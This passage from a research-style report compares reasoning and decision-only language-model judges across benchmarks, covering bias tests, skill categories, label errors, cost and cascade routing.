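| Worse answer cites a fake web address | 68 | 70 | +2 |
| Better answer sounds angry | 9 | 14 | +5 |
| Better answer sounds fearful | 18 | 22 | +4 |
| Better answer sounds sad | 21 | 31 | +10 |
| Worse answer sounds cheerful | 98 | 98 | 0 |
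| Worse answer is longer | 97 | 97 | 0 |

Only the gain on sad rewrites reaches about twice its standard error. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.6 changed its verdict on most pairs when the better answer was rewritten to sound angry, fearful or sad. Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking did much the same, keeping 9% of its verdicts after an angry rewrite and 42% after a sad one. Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional rewrites of the better answer also lowered a typical decision-only judge's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

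Reasoning may help so little because there is no error to find. In the pairs CALM uses for emotional rewrites, both answers are meant to reach the correct result, and the better one is mainly clearer. Subramanian used two models to check the rewrites, and by that check most had kept the original content. A judge that prefers the calm answer is still choosing a correct one, and many users would probably make the same choice. CALM counts the changed verdict as a bias because the facts stayed the same, but whether tone should affect the verdict depends on what the judge is supposed to reward.

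Fake citations are more clearly irrelevant to quality, and they changed about 30% of GPT-5.6's verdicts in both modes. Not all of these changes were harmful. Some verdicts would have changed on a second run anyway, and Lukassen and colleagues note that a citation can make a judge doubt an answer as well as trust it more. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that judges sometimes became more accurate when a false authority was added to the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 68% to 81% on one preference dataset.

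Their comparison of related models gave mixed results. The percentages below are the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the false citation, averaged over four datasets of each kind. The factual questions are multiple-choice items with ten options, so they test a model's ability to answer as much as its ability to judge.

| Standard model, reasoning model | Preference pairs (%) | Factual questions (%) |
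|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 91, 90 | 55, 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the same model distilled from R1 | 94, 83 | 55, 39 |

R1's advantage over V3 on factual questions comes mostly from math, where R1 kept 92% of its answers and V3 kept 51%, and from chemistry, where R1 kept 79% and V3 kept 30%. In history and psychology, R1 led by only 8 and 2 points. A model that can work out the answer has less reason to trust a citation, which would explain why the benefit is largest in subjects that involve calculation. The distilled Llama model did not show this benefit and was less consistent than the original on both kinds of data. Its results are also unstable, since its math accuracy before any false claim was 37% in one experiment and 57% in another.

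## Items from several benchmarks pooled by skill and relabelled by people

The label "reasoning" covers code and math in RewardBench but logic puzzles in JudgeBench. To reduce this inconsistency, Li and colleagues regrouped 9,350 items from four benchmarks by the skill each one tests. They compared JEV, the decision-only judge from their RM-Bench tests, with GPT-6 on every item, and then had people recheck some of the labels.

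The items include 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, 350 from JudgeBench and 4,500 from RM-Bench (nine for each of 500 prompts). The other 3,000 items come from HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark for detecting false statements by language models. In HaluEval, the judge receives a question, a passage of evidence and one answer, and decides whether the evidence supports the answer. Each of 1,500 questions appears once with a correct answer and once with a hallucinated one, which contradicts the evidence or adds an unsupported claim.

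### How the two judges differ

TypeSafe AI developed JEV. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes a new architecture and a training method intended to produce accurate probabilities. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* recommends the model for judgments that a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds, and advises users to break up any question that needs extended reasoning. GPT-6 reasoned at low effort before answering. Both judges could return only a verdict and probabilities.

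The judges are different models, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. TypeSafe does not publish JEV's size or training data, and Li and colleagues did not equalise computation between the judges. GPT-6 might also have done better at higher effort.

Results for GPT-5.6 on JudgeBench give a rough idea of how much reasoning contributes. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning at medium effort raised the model's score by 8.7 points to 93.1%. Li and colleagues also measured 93.1%, with reasoning at low effort. JEV scores 81.0%, or 12.1 points less, when its probabilities are averaged over both answer orders, as Subramanian's were. If both studies used the same version of GPT-5.6, reasoning accounts for 8.7 of those 12.1 points. The prompts differed, so this is only an estimate, but using low effort does not seem to have reduced GPT-5.6's JudgeBench score much.

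Training can matter as much as reasoning. The open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 74.3% on JudgeBench with low-effort reasoning and 69.7% when Li and colleagues took the verdict directly from the probabilities it assigned to the labels, a difference within the noise. Perplexity's Decider, a version of the same model trained to return decisions without text, scored 82.6%.

### Results by skill

| Skill | Items | JEV (%) | GPT-6 (%) | JEV minus GPT-6 (points) | 95% interval |
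|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | 1,272 | 86.1 | 83.9 | +2.2 | −0.6 to +5.1 |
| Safety, should refuse | 1,209 | 96.5 | 94.5 | +2.1 | −0.4 to +4.5 |
| Factuality with evidence | 3,000 | 87.3 | 88.4 | −1.1 | −1.9 to −0.3 |
| Safety, should answer | 792 | 88.3 | 89.9 | −1.6 | −5.4 to +2.0 |
| Expert knowledge | 143 | 83.9 | 90.9 | −7.0 | −13.3 to −0.7 |
| Instruction following | 355 | 82.3 | 89.9 | −7.6 | −11.3 to −4.0 |
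| Code | 1,302 | 78.8 | 91.7 | −12.9 | −18.1 to −7.8 |
| Math | 1,179 | 81.8 | 96.2 | −14.3 | −18.8 to −10.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 98 | 68.4 | 95.9 | −27.6 | −36.7 to −18.4 |

The judges score within about two points of each other on chat, safety and factuality. GPT-6 leads in every other category, and it makes 79% fewer errors than JEV in math and 87% fewer in logic.

JEV gets 12.7% of the factuality items and 16.1% of the knowledge items wrong, yet GPT-6 leads it by 1.1 points on factuality and 7.0 points on knowledge. The room for improvement is too similar to explain the pattern, although some of JEV's apparent errors on factuality come from wrong labels.

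Only the chat, safety, code and math categories combine several benchmarks. The factuality items all come from HaluEval, the instruction-following items from the LLMBar pairs in RewardBench, and the knowledge and logic items from JudgeBench. The logic gap could therefore partly reflect how hard JudgeBench is overall. JudgeBench's difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because GPT-6 leads by only 7.5 points on its math pairs.

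The regrouping also apparently moved 11 JudgeBench pairs from knowledge to math. JudgeBench has 154 knowledge pairs and 56 math pairs, but Li and colleagues count 143 and 67. The moved pairs are presumably the math questions from the college exams that supply the knowledge category.

### Reading a verdict and working it out

Li and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing verdicts that a judge can reach by reading the text from verdicts that it has to derive. Reading is enough to tell whether an answer refuses a dangerous request, and mostly enough to tell whether a passage supports a claim. But to judge a solution to a math problem, the judge usually has to solve the problem or check each step.

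One JudgeBench item asks how far a parachutist falls from rest before reaching 95% of terminal speed. With a mass m of 80 and a drag constant k of 0.27, the distance is

−m ln(1 − 0.95²) / (2k) ≈ 345 meters

One response chooses 345 meters after a flawed derivation, and the other gets 270 meters. JEV gave the 270-meter response a probability of 91%, but GPT-6 gave the correct response 94%. JudgeBench counts physics questions like this one as knowledge, but judging this one takes more than knowing the formula.

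Li and colleagues tested whether JEV preferred the wrong response because it penalised a flawed derivation in the correct one. They told JEV to put the correctness of the final answer first and reran all of JudgeBench. Accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 79.4%, and did not change when they counted both answer orders. JEV also trails GPT-6 by 19 points on pairs of similar length, so a preference for longer answers does not explain its deficit either.

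The distinction can be tested within a single skill, because the three sources of code and math items require different amounts of work.

| Skill and source | Pairs | JEV (%) | GPT-6 (%) | JEV minus GPT-6 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, RewardBench | 297 | 100.0 | 99.3 | +0.7 |
| Code, RM-Bench | 963 | 72.4 | 89.1 | −16.7 |
| Code, JudgeBench | 42 | 76.2 | 97.6 | −21.4 |
| Math, RewardBench | 149 | 94.0 | 100.0 | −6.0 |
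| Math, JudgeBench | 67 | 83.6 | 91.0 | −7.5 |
| Math, RM-Bench | 963 | 79.9 | 96.0 | −16.1 |

RewardBench's code pairs test code repair, and Li and colleagues note that the bugs are visible in the text. Both judges find nearly all of them. On JudgeBench's contest problems, taken from LiveCodeBench, a judge may have to trace what each program does. JEV trails by 21.4 points on these problems, or nine of 42 pairs.

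A category called "code" can therefore show no gap or a large one, depending on its items. The pooled figure of 12.9 points combines 297 pairs with almost no gap and 1,005 pairs with an average gap of about 17 points. Adding more RewardBench pairs would shrink the pooled gap even if neither judge changed. Training data could also contribute to the difference between the two sets of pairs, because Li and colleagues cannot rule out that JEV was trained on some benchmark items.

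Difficult subject matter can also become easy to judge when the grading criteria already state what a correct answer contains, because the judge only has to look for it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive reasoning models on 5,003 combinations of a text and a grading criterion. One of its nine sets contains students' chemistry answers, which are judged on whether they include particular points. JEV agreed with the teaching assistants' grades 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% to 79.2% for the reasoning models.

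Across all nine sets, JEV did significantly better than a reasoning model in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in 4. Raising the other models' reasoning effort did not change the overall conclusions. Most of these sets contain human ratings of essays, dialogue or general answers. Earlier tests comparing the same model with and without reasoning also found little benefit from reasoning on this kind of material.

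Instruction following fits the distinction less well. A judge needs no calculation to notice that an answer addresses the wrong request, yet JEV trails GPT-6 by 18.2 points on LLMBar's adversarial pairs where the wrong answer responds to a similar instruction. The two match on LLMBar's natural pairs. In another RewardBench pair, a user asks for one more line of a poem. JEV gave a probability of 97% to a six-line continuation, while GPT-6 gave 86% to the one-line answer. In both cases the text contains the relevant information, but the judge has to attend to it rather than to the more impressive answer.

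Li and colleagues therefore name a second weakness in JEV, elaborate wrong answers, which they also found on RM-Bench. Adding this weakness accounts for the exceptions but makes the explanation less precise. They analysed the skills after collecting the results, and nobody sorted the items beforehand into those that require reading and those that require derivation. The distinction between reading and derivation describes most of the pattern well, but it still needs a test in which people classify the items before the results are collected.

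Low-effort reasoning also doesn't improve every verdict that depends on knowledge outside the text. Li and colleagues tested 200 general responses from HaluEval without evidence, so the judge had to spot false claims from its own knowledge. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4, reasoning at low effort, 56.0%; guessing would give 50%. On 400 summaries accompanied by their source documents, both scored close to 70%. The two samples also differ in other ways, but a judge has little to reason from when it lacks the relevant facts.

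### Easy, moderately hard and very hard items

Li and colleagues also grouped the RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval items by difficulty, which they measured by counting the wrong verdicts each item received from the 13 other language models in the study.

| Other judges that are wrong | Items | JEV (%) | GPT-6 (%) | JEV minus GPT-6 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,286 | 99.8 | 99.7 | +0.1 |
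| 1–2 | 639 | 95.5 | 95.8 | −0.3 |
| 3–5 | 359 | 71.9 | 85.0 | −13.1 |
| 6–9 | 255 | 40.8 | 56.1 | −15.3 |
| 10–13 | 311 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the 614 items (only 13% of the total) that three to nine of the other judges get wrong. On JudgeBench alone, the gap is 28.9 points on items that three to five of them get wrong and 42.2 points on items that six to nine get wrong.

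This is how JEV and GPT-6 can both score 92.5% on the full sample of RewardBench pairs but score very differently on JudgeBench, where moderately hard items are much more common.

Some of the gap on items of middling difficulty comes from how difficulty was measured. Four of the 13 other judges gave their verdicts without reasoning. An item that only those four get wrong falls into the group with three to five errors, and a reasoning judge should beat JEV on such an item. The easiest items show no gap because neither judge has room to improve on them.

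On the hardest items, both judges score 9.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so difficulty alone cannot explain the result. Either the items lead nearly every judge to the same wrong answer or many of the labels are wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern on their grading criteria. When JEV was most confident but its verdict differed from the human label, the reasoning models agreed with JEV 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

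### What changed when people checked the labels

To separate wrong verdicts from wrong labels, Li and colleagues had an annotator recheck all 163 items in a subset of 990 that JEV or GPT-6 got wrong according to the benchmark. They added 20 items that both judges got right. The annotator saw neither the original labels nor the judges' verdicts, and could use reference works, calculators and code.

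On 108 of the 163 items, one judge agreed with the original label and the other did not. The table shows which judge people sided with on these items, and how the new labels changed the gap between the judges across each subset.

| Benchmark | Items in subset | Disputed | People chose JEV, GPT-6, undecided | Gap by original labels (points) | Gap by human verdicts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
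| RewardBench | 400 | 29 | 5, 17, 7 | −1.3 | −3.0 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 69 | 1, 57, 11 | −14.6 | −16.0 |
| HaluEval | 240 | 10 | 2, 8, 0 | +0.8 | −2.5 |

GPT-6 ties overall on the 1,500 pairs under the original RewardBench labels, but leads by 3.0 points on the 400-pair subset under the human verdicts. Relabelling accounts for 1.7 points of that lead, since GPT-6 was already 1.3 points ahead on the subset under the original labels.

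People confirmed the original JudgeBench labels on 56 of the 60 disputed pairs where those labels favoured GPT-6, and were undecided on the other four. They preferred GPT-6's verdict in all 27 logic disputes, all nine coding disputes and all seven math disputes that they could settle. The knowledge results were less clear. People preferred GPT-6's verdict in 14 disputes and JEV's in one, and were undecided on seven.

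HaluEval had the most label errors. Both judges disagreed with the original label on 26 answers, and people agreed with the judges on 24 of them. Usually the error was a supported answer labelled as hallucinated. In one HaluEval question that Li and colleagues used in a separate test, the reference answer is "1930s" and the answer labelled wrong is "the period of Great Depression". These refer to roughly the same period, so a judge that accepts both answers loses a point.

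Label errors can hide an advantage even when they occur at random. If a judge's true accuracy on two-way items is a and a share e of the labels is wrong, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the measured gap between two judges is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e). With 10% of labels wrong, a true lead of 10 points appears as 8.

On HaluEval, label errors reversed the order of the two judges. People overturned 28 of the 240 labels, or about 12%. Errors at that rate should have reduced GPT-6's true lead of 2.5 points to 1.9, but the original labels put JEV ahead by 0.8 points. This happened because four of the overturned labels were on answers where the two judges disagreed, and all four had favoured JEV. Correcting the labels reduced JEV's errors from 30 to ten and GPT-6's from 32 to four. Four labels are too few to show that HaluEval generally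 favours JEV.

Some label errors systematically favour less careful judges. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 15 suspect pairs in RewardBench's chat category, all with labels based on which model was generally stronger. In one, the user wants the errors in a transcription corrected. The answer labelled better is long and introduces new mistakes, while the answer labelled worse is a clean rewrite. On this pair, a judge that prefers longer answers therefore scores higher than one that checks the corrections.

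Errors like this could matter for one of the few results in JEV's favour, its 6.9-point lead over GPT-6 on RewardBench's chat pairs (22 of 318). Correcting a label that had favoured JEV over GPT-6 cuts the lead by two pairs, because JEV loses a correct verdict and GPT-6 gains one. Eleven such corrections would remove the lead. It is not known whether JEV and GPT-6 disagree on the suspect pairs.

The human verdicts also have weaknesses. Li and colleagues had planned to use two human annotators, but one team member, who knew the purpose of the study, judged all 183 items. A language model, Claude Fable 5.1, made the second set of judgments. One of the study's authors settled disagreements between the annotator and the model, but no second person checked the items on which they agreed, although the model may make the same kinds of mistake as the judges under test.

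This matters most on RewardBench. The annotator and the model agreed on only 58% of its items, compared with 84% on JudgeBench and 93% on HaluEval, so the author had to settle 21 of the 50 RewardBench items. GPT-6's 3.0-point lead on RewardBench amounts to 12 pairs, and reversing six decisions would remove it. The 95% interval, from 0.8 to 5.3 points, allows for chance in the choice of pairs but not for mistakes by the people who judged them. On JudgeBench, 28 decisions would have to be reversed to remove GPT-6's lead.

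## What reasoning costs in each category

GPT-6 outperformed JEV but cost much more. On a panel of 120 judgments, Li and colleagues estimated fees of $12.18 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 and $0.044 for JEV. These fees also reflect other differences between the models, so it is better to measure the added expense of reasoning by comparing how much text or computation the same model uses with thinking on and off.

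### Tokens per verdict

Zhang and colleagues recorded how many tokens three Qwen3 models used per verdict in each mode. The standard mode also wrote a short explanation, so the token ratio compares long text with short text. The overall results on their test data were:

| Model | Standard (%) | Reasoning (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed | Tokens, reasoning ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
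| 1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 8.3 | 28% | 19.1 |
| 4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 4.5 | 25% | 6.3 |
| 8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 5.7 | 32% | 6.4 |

Zhang and colleagues also plotted each category's gain in accuracy against its token ratio. Math and coding gained the most accuracy, both overall and per extra token, while safety and knowledge gained little or none from the extra tokens.

The token ratio also depends on the material. For the 4B model, it was 3.4 on WildGuardMix (safety prompts), 4.7 on OffsetBias (training pairs from the project that produced EvalBiasBench), and 11.2 on Magpie Ultra (synthetic data that includes math and coding tasks). Reasoning therefore seems to be longest on the kind of item where it helps most, though three datasets are weak evidence.

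In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a standard judge and a reasoning judge compared two answers to the question of how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The standard judge preferred the more detailed answer, even though that answer miscounted the contribution of 49, which has 7 as a factor twice. The reasoning judge used its extra tokens to calculate the total, 7 + 1 = 8, and chose the correct answer.

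In another example, from JudgeBench's knowledge category, reasoning made the verdict worse. The question is about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The standard judge picked the better answer, which gives option D. The reasoning judge decided that the correct option was I, which involves a 128 Hz tuning fork, and picked the other answer. It also faulted the better answer for not fully explaining why 128 Hz is preferable to 256 Hz.

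Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to irrelevant considerations introduced during reasoning. In this case, a factual error about the medicine seems to have mattered more. The standard judge's success is not very reassuring, because it judged D, G and I all correct and chose the better answer partly for its detail.

### Why computation rises less than token counts

Jayarao and colleagues report much smaller increases in computation for the same family of models. They estimated the total number of arithmetic operations, including those needed to read the prompt and the two answers. The table gives their results for Qwen3 4B. In the last column, one unit of computation is the amount the judge uses in that category with thinking off.

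| Category | Total computation, on ÷ off | Computation for output only, on ÷ off | Accuracy gain (points) | Points per extra unit of total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.47 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Hard chat | 1.87 | 4.8 | 18.7 | 21 |
| Safety | 1.50 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Reasoning | 2.45 | 7.3 | 19.0 | 13 |

Thinking lengthens the output but leaves the input unchanged. If reading the input takes a share s of the original computation and thinking multiplies the output computation by k, the total grows by a factor of

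s + (1 − s)k

In chat, reading takes about 84% of the original computation, so producing 4.1 times as much output raises the total to only about 1.5 times the original (0.84 + 0.16 × 4.1). The output ratios, from 3.6 to 7.3, are close to Zhang and colleagues' token ratios for the 4B model, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from what each study counts.

Total computation understates the expense and delay of reasoning for many users. Providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and a model processes its input in parallel but generates its output one token at a time. In Subramanian's laptop tests, Qwen3.5-4B with thinking took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, while Kev-4B, its decision-only counterpart, took 0.70 seconds.

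The last column of the table casts some doubt on the claim that math and coding gain the most per unit of extra computation. Hard chat gained about as many points as the reasoning category and needed less extra computation. At 1.7B, chat and hard chat both gained about 20 points per extra unit of computation, compared with 11 for the reasoning category. However, most of that category's gain at 4B probably came from math, so math alone might match hard chat.

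### Less reasoning on every item

A developer can reduce the cost by having the judge reason less on every item or reason on fewer items. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested the first approach with ten reasoning models. For each of 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects, the judges saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer and the verified correct answer, and had to decide whether Gemini was right.

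Accuracy averaged 96.5% across all combinations of model, prompt and effort level. Lowering the effort from medium, the default, to low changed about 2% of verdicts and shifted accuracy by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. On the 47 items the judges disagreed on most, it changed 13.5% of verdicts but shifted accuracy by an average of only 0.3 points.

This result is weak evidence about judging without a reference, where higher effort had raised o3-mini's score on JudgeBench's logic puzzles by 20 points. The labels also left little room for large differences, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the majority verdict as the label, and at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on 553 of the 600 items.

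A good reference can also save a lot of money. In Subramanian's best-of-16 test, writing one reference with GPT-5.6 and checking all 16 answers against it with Jev cost about half a cent per question. Using GPT-5.6 with reasoning to score the 16 answers cost 8.3 cents, with similar accuracy.

### Choosing which items need reasoning

The second approach, called routing, uses the reasoning judge only where it is likely to help. In one design, a separate model called a router first predicts whether each item is worth the extra compute of reasoning. In the other, called a cascade, a judge that uses little compute gives a verdict on every item, and a stronger judge replaces that verdict when the first judge's confidence is low.

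Zhang and colleagues built a router called RACER. They ran a Qwen3 model in both modes on about 40,000 training pairs and recorded whether each verdict was correct and how many tokens it took. A small neural network then learned to choose a mode from a numerical representation of the prompt and the two answers. Its basic objective is to

maximise E[r(z, a)] subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

Here z is the item, a is the chosen mode, r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and c is token use relative to the standard mode. E is the average over all items. A budget of C = 3 lets the judge use, on average, three times as many tokens as the standard mode.

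Training enforces the budget by putting a price λ on each unit of cost. Apart from a term that keeps some randomness in the choices, the best policy is to use reasoning when

expected gain in accuracy > λ × extra cost

Suppose a pair passes if its expected gain exceeds 1.5 percentage points per unit of extra cost. A math pair with an extra cost of 8 units needs a gain of more than 12 points, so it passes with an expected gain of 20. A safety pair with an extra cost of 2.4 units needs more than 3.6 points, so it fails with an expected gain of 1.

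On data from the same sources as the training pairs, RACER matched and often beat the accuracy of constant reasoning at about half the cost. It can do better than constant reasoning because the standard mode gets some items right that the reasoning mode gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on two related 8-billion-parameter Llama models:

| Policy | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard judge only | 67.3 | 1.00 |
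| Reasoning on randomly chosen pairs | 73.0 | 2.44 |
| RACER, budget of 2 | 79.4 | 2.05 |
| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.9 | 2.89 |
| Reasoning judge only | 79.9 | 4.12 |

With a budget of 2, RACER achieved about 96% of the gain from reasoning on every pair at half the cost, so a large part of the full reasoning budget had gone to pairs that did not need reasoning.

RACER's advantage over other routers was smaller. On the three benchmarks, with a budget of 4, it beat the best of three existing methods by about one point or less at each Qwen3 size. The budget matters more for some models than for others. The 1.7B judge scored 72.2% with RACER, compared with 78.4% when it always reasoned, because one reasoned verdict used about 19 units.

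When Zhang and colleagues asked the standard mode whether it needed to reason about a pair, it answered yes more than 99% of the time at every model size, so letting the model choose saved almost nothing.

### Escalation rates by benchmark

Li and colleagues tested a cascade, with JEV as the cheaper judge and GPT-6 as the stronger one. They had JEV judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its probabilities. If JEV's preferred answer had an average probability of at least 0.9, they kept its verdict. Otherwise they escalated the pair to GPT-6, which judged it without seeing JEV's verdict. The share of pairs escalated in each category is a second measure of how much that category needs reasoning.

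| Pairs | JEV alone (%) | Escalated (%) | Cascade (%) | GPT-6 alone (%) | Fee, share of GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 | 92.8 | 25 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o answers, 270 | 81.3 | 65 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 67% |
| JudgeBench, Claude answers, 170 | 70.9 | 63 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 66% |
| PPE correctness, 400 | 78.2 | 59 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 60% |

On HaluEval's factuality items, the cascade escalated only 17% of answers at the same threshold and came within 0.2 points of GPT-6. Most of the savings are therefore in ordinary preference and factuality, where the gaps between the judges were also small in the skill comparison.

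An escalation rate measures uncertainty, and many uncertain verdicts are correct. Among escalated pairs, JEV was wrong on only about 24% in RewardBench and about 26% in JudgeBench's GPT-4o set. The two benchmarks differ so much because JEV is uncertain more often on JudgeBench, where it also makes about 2.6 times as many errors. Even on JudgeBench, a perfect router would have needed GPT-6 for less than a fifth of the pairs.

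Subramanian's version of the cascade used a decision-only judge first and escalated some pairs to Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking. On LLMBar, the instruction-following benchmark, escalating 17% of pairs was enough to match Opus at 91.7%. On JudgeBench, the cascade escalated 60% of pairs and still scored two points below Opus. Reasoning had helped small judges a great deal on LLMBar, but few LLMBar pairs still need it when the first judge is strong.

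Confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts are wrong on exact constraints. Li and colleagues measured how often a correct verdict had higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 57% for PPE's IFEval pairs and between 69% and 81% for its other sources. A cascade would therefore have to escalate many correct verdicts on exact constraints to catch the wrong ones.

### Thresholds that failed to transfer

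A threshold that preserves accuracy on one benchmark can be too low on another. Li and colleagues chose thresholds on 96 labelled pairs, taking the one that escalated the fewest pairs while keeping accuracy no more than two points below the stronger judge's. With GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge, this gave a threshold of 0.7. On new RewardBench pairs, the cascade scored 0.8 points above GPT-5.6 alone. On new JudgeBench pairs, it escalated only 28.5% and scored 4.8 points below GPT-5.6 alone.

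Only 32 of the 96 pairs came from JudgeBench, so easy RewardBench pairs largely determined the choice of threshold. In simulations with GPT-6 as the stronger judge, the rule lost more than two points 40% to 50% of the time, however many labels it used. Li and colleagues reduced this risk to about 5% with a stricter rule that allowed for sampling error, and to 0.6% when they also chose a separate threshold for each benchmark.

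They then tested the stricter procedure live on the PPE pairs and JudgeBench's Claude pairs, using 100 labelled pairs from each to set the thresholds, which came out at 0.95 for PPE and 0.99 for JudgeBench. The cascade matched GPT-6 at 90.2% overall, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and cost about three quarters as much as GPT-6 alone. It was hardly any faster, with a median of 1.87 seconds per pair compared with 1.91.

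JEV can be confident and wrong when style is misleading. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the cascade scored one point below GPT-6 with a threshold of 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.99 closed the gap but escalated 76% of the pairs.

Token use can also differ between the data a router is trained on and the data it is used on. A router trained on WildGuardMix, where reasoning uses 3.4 times as many tokens as standard judging, may exceed its budget on OffsetBias, where it uses 4.7 times as many. RACER can guard against this by giving more weight during training to items that use more tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' test, this kept the router within its budget but made it less accurate than versions without this weighting.

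### A fast and a slow mode in one model

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a standard judge and a reasoning judge in one reward model built on Qwen3. The model first gives a fast verdict, based on the probabilities it assigns to A and B as the next token. Its confidence is low if the two probabilities are close and other tokens also receive a noticeable share. In that case, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which the model has learned to follow with long reasoning.

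Results for the 8-billion-parameter version were:

| Benchmark | Fast only (%) | Slow only (%) | Combined (%) | Tokens saved, combined against slow only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6% |

The combined model is about as accurate as one that always reasons. It saves the most tokens on RewardBench and the fewest on JudgeBench, the same order as in the other studies. On JudgeBench, it uses nearly as many tokens as the model that always reasons and still gets 27% of the verdicts wrong. Low confidence indicates that the fast verdict is unreliable, but not whether the model can solve the problem by reasoning for longer.
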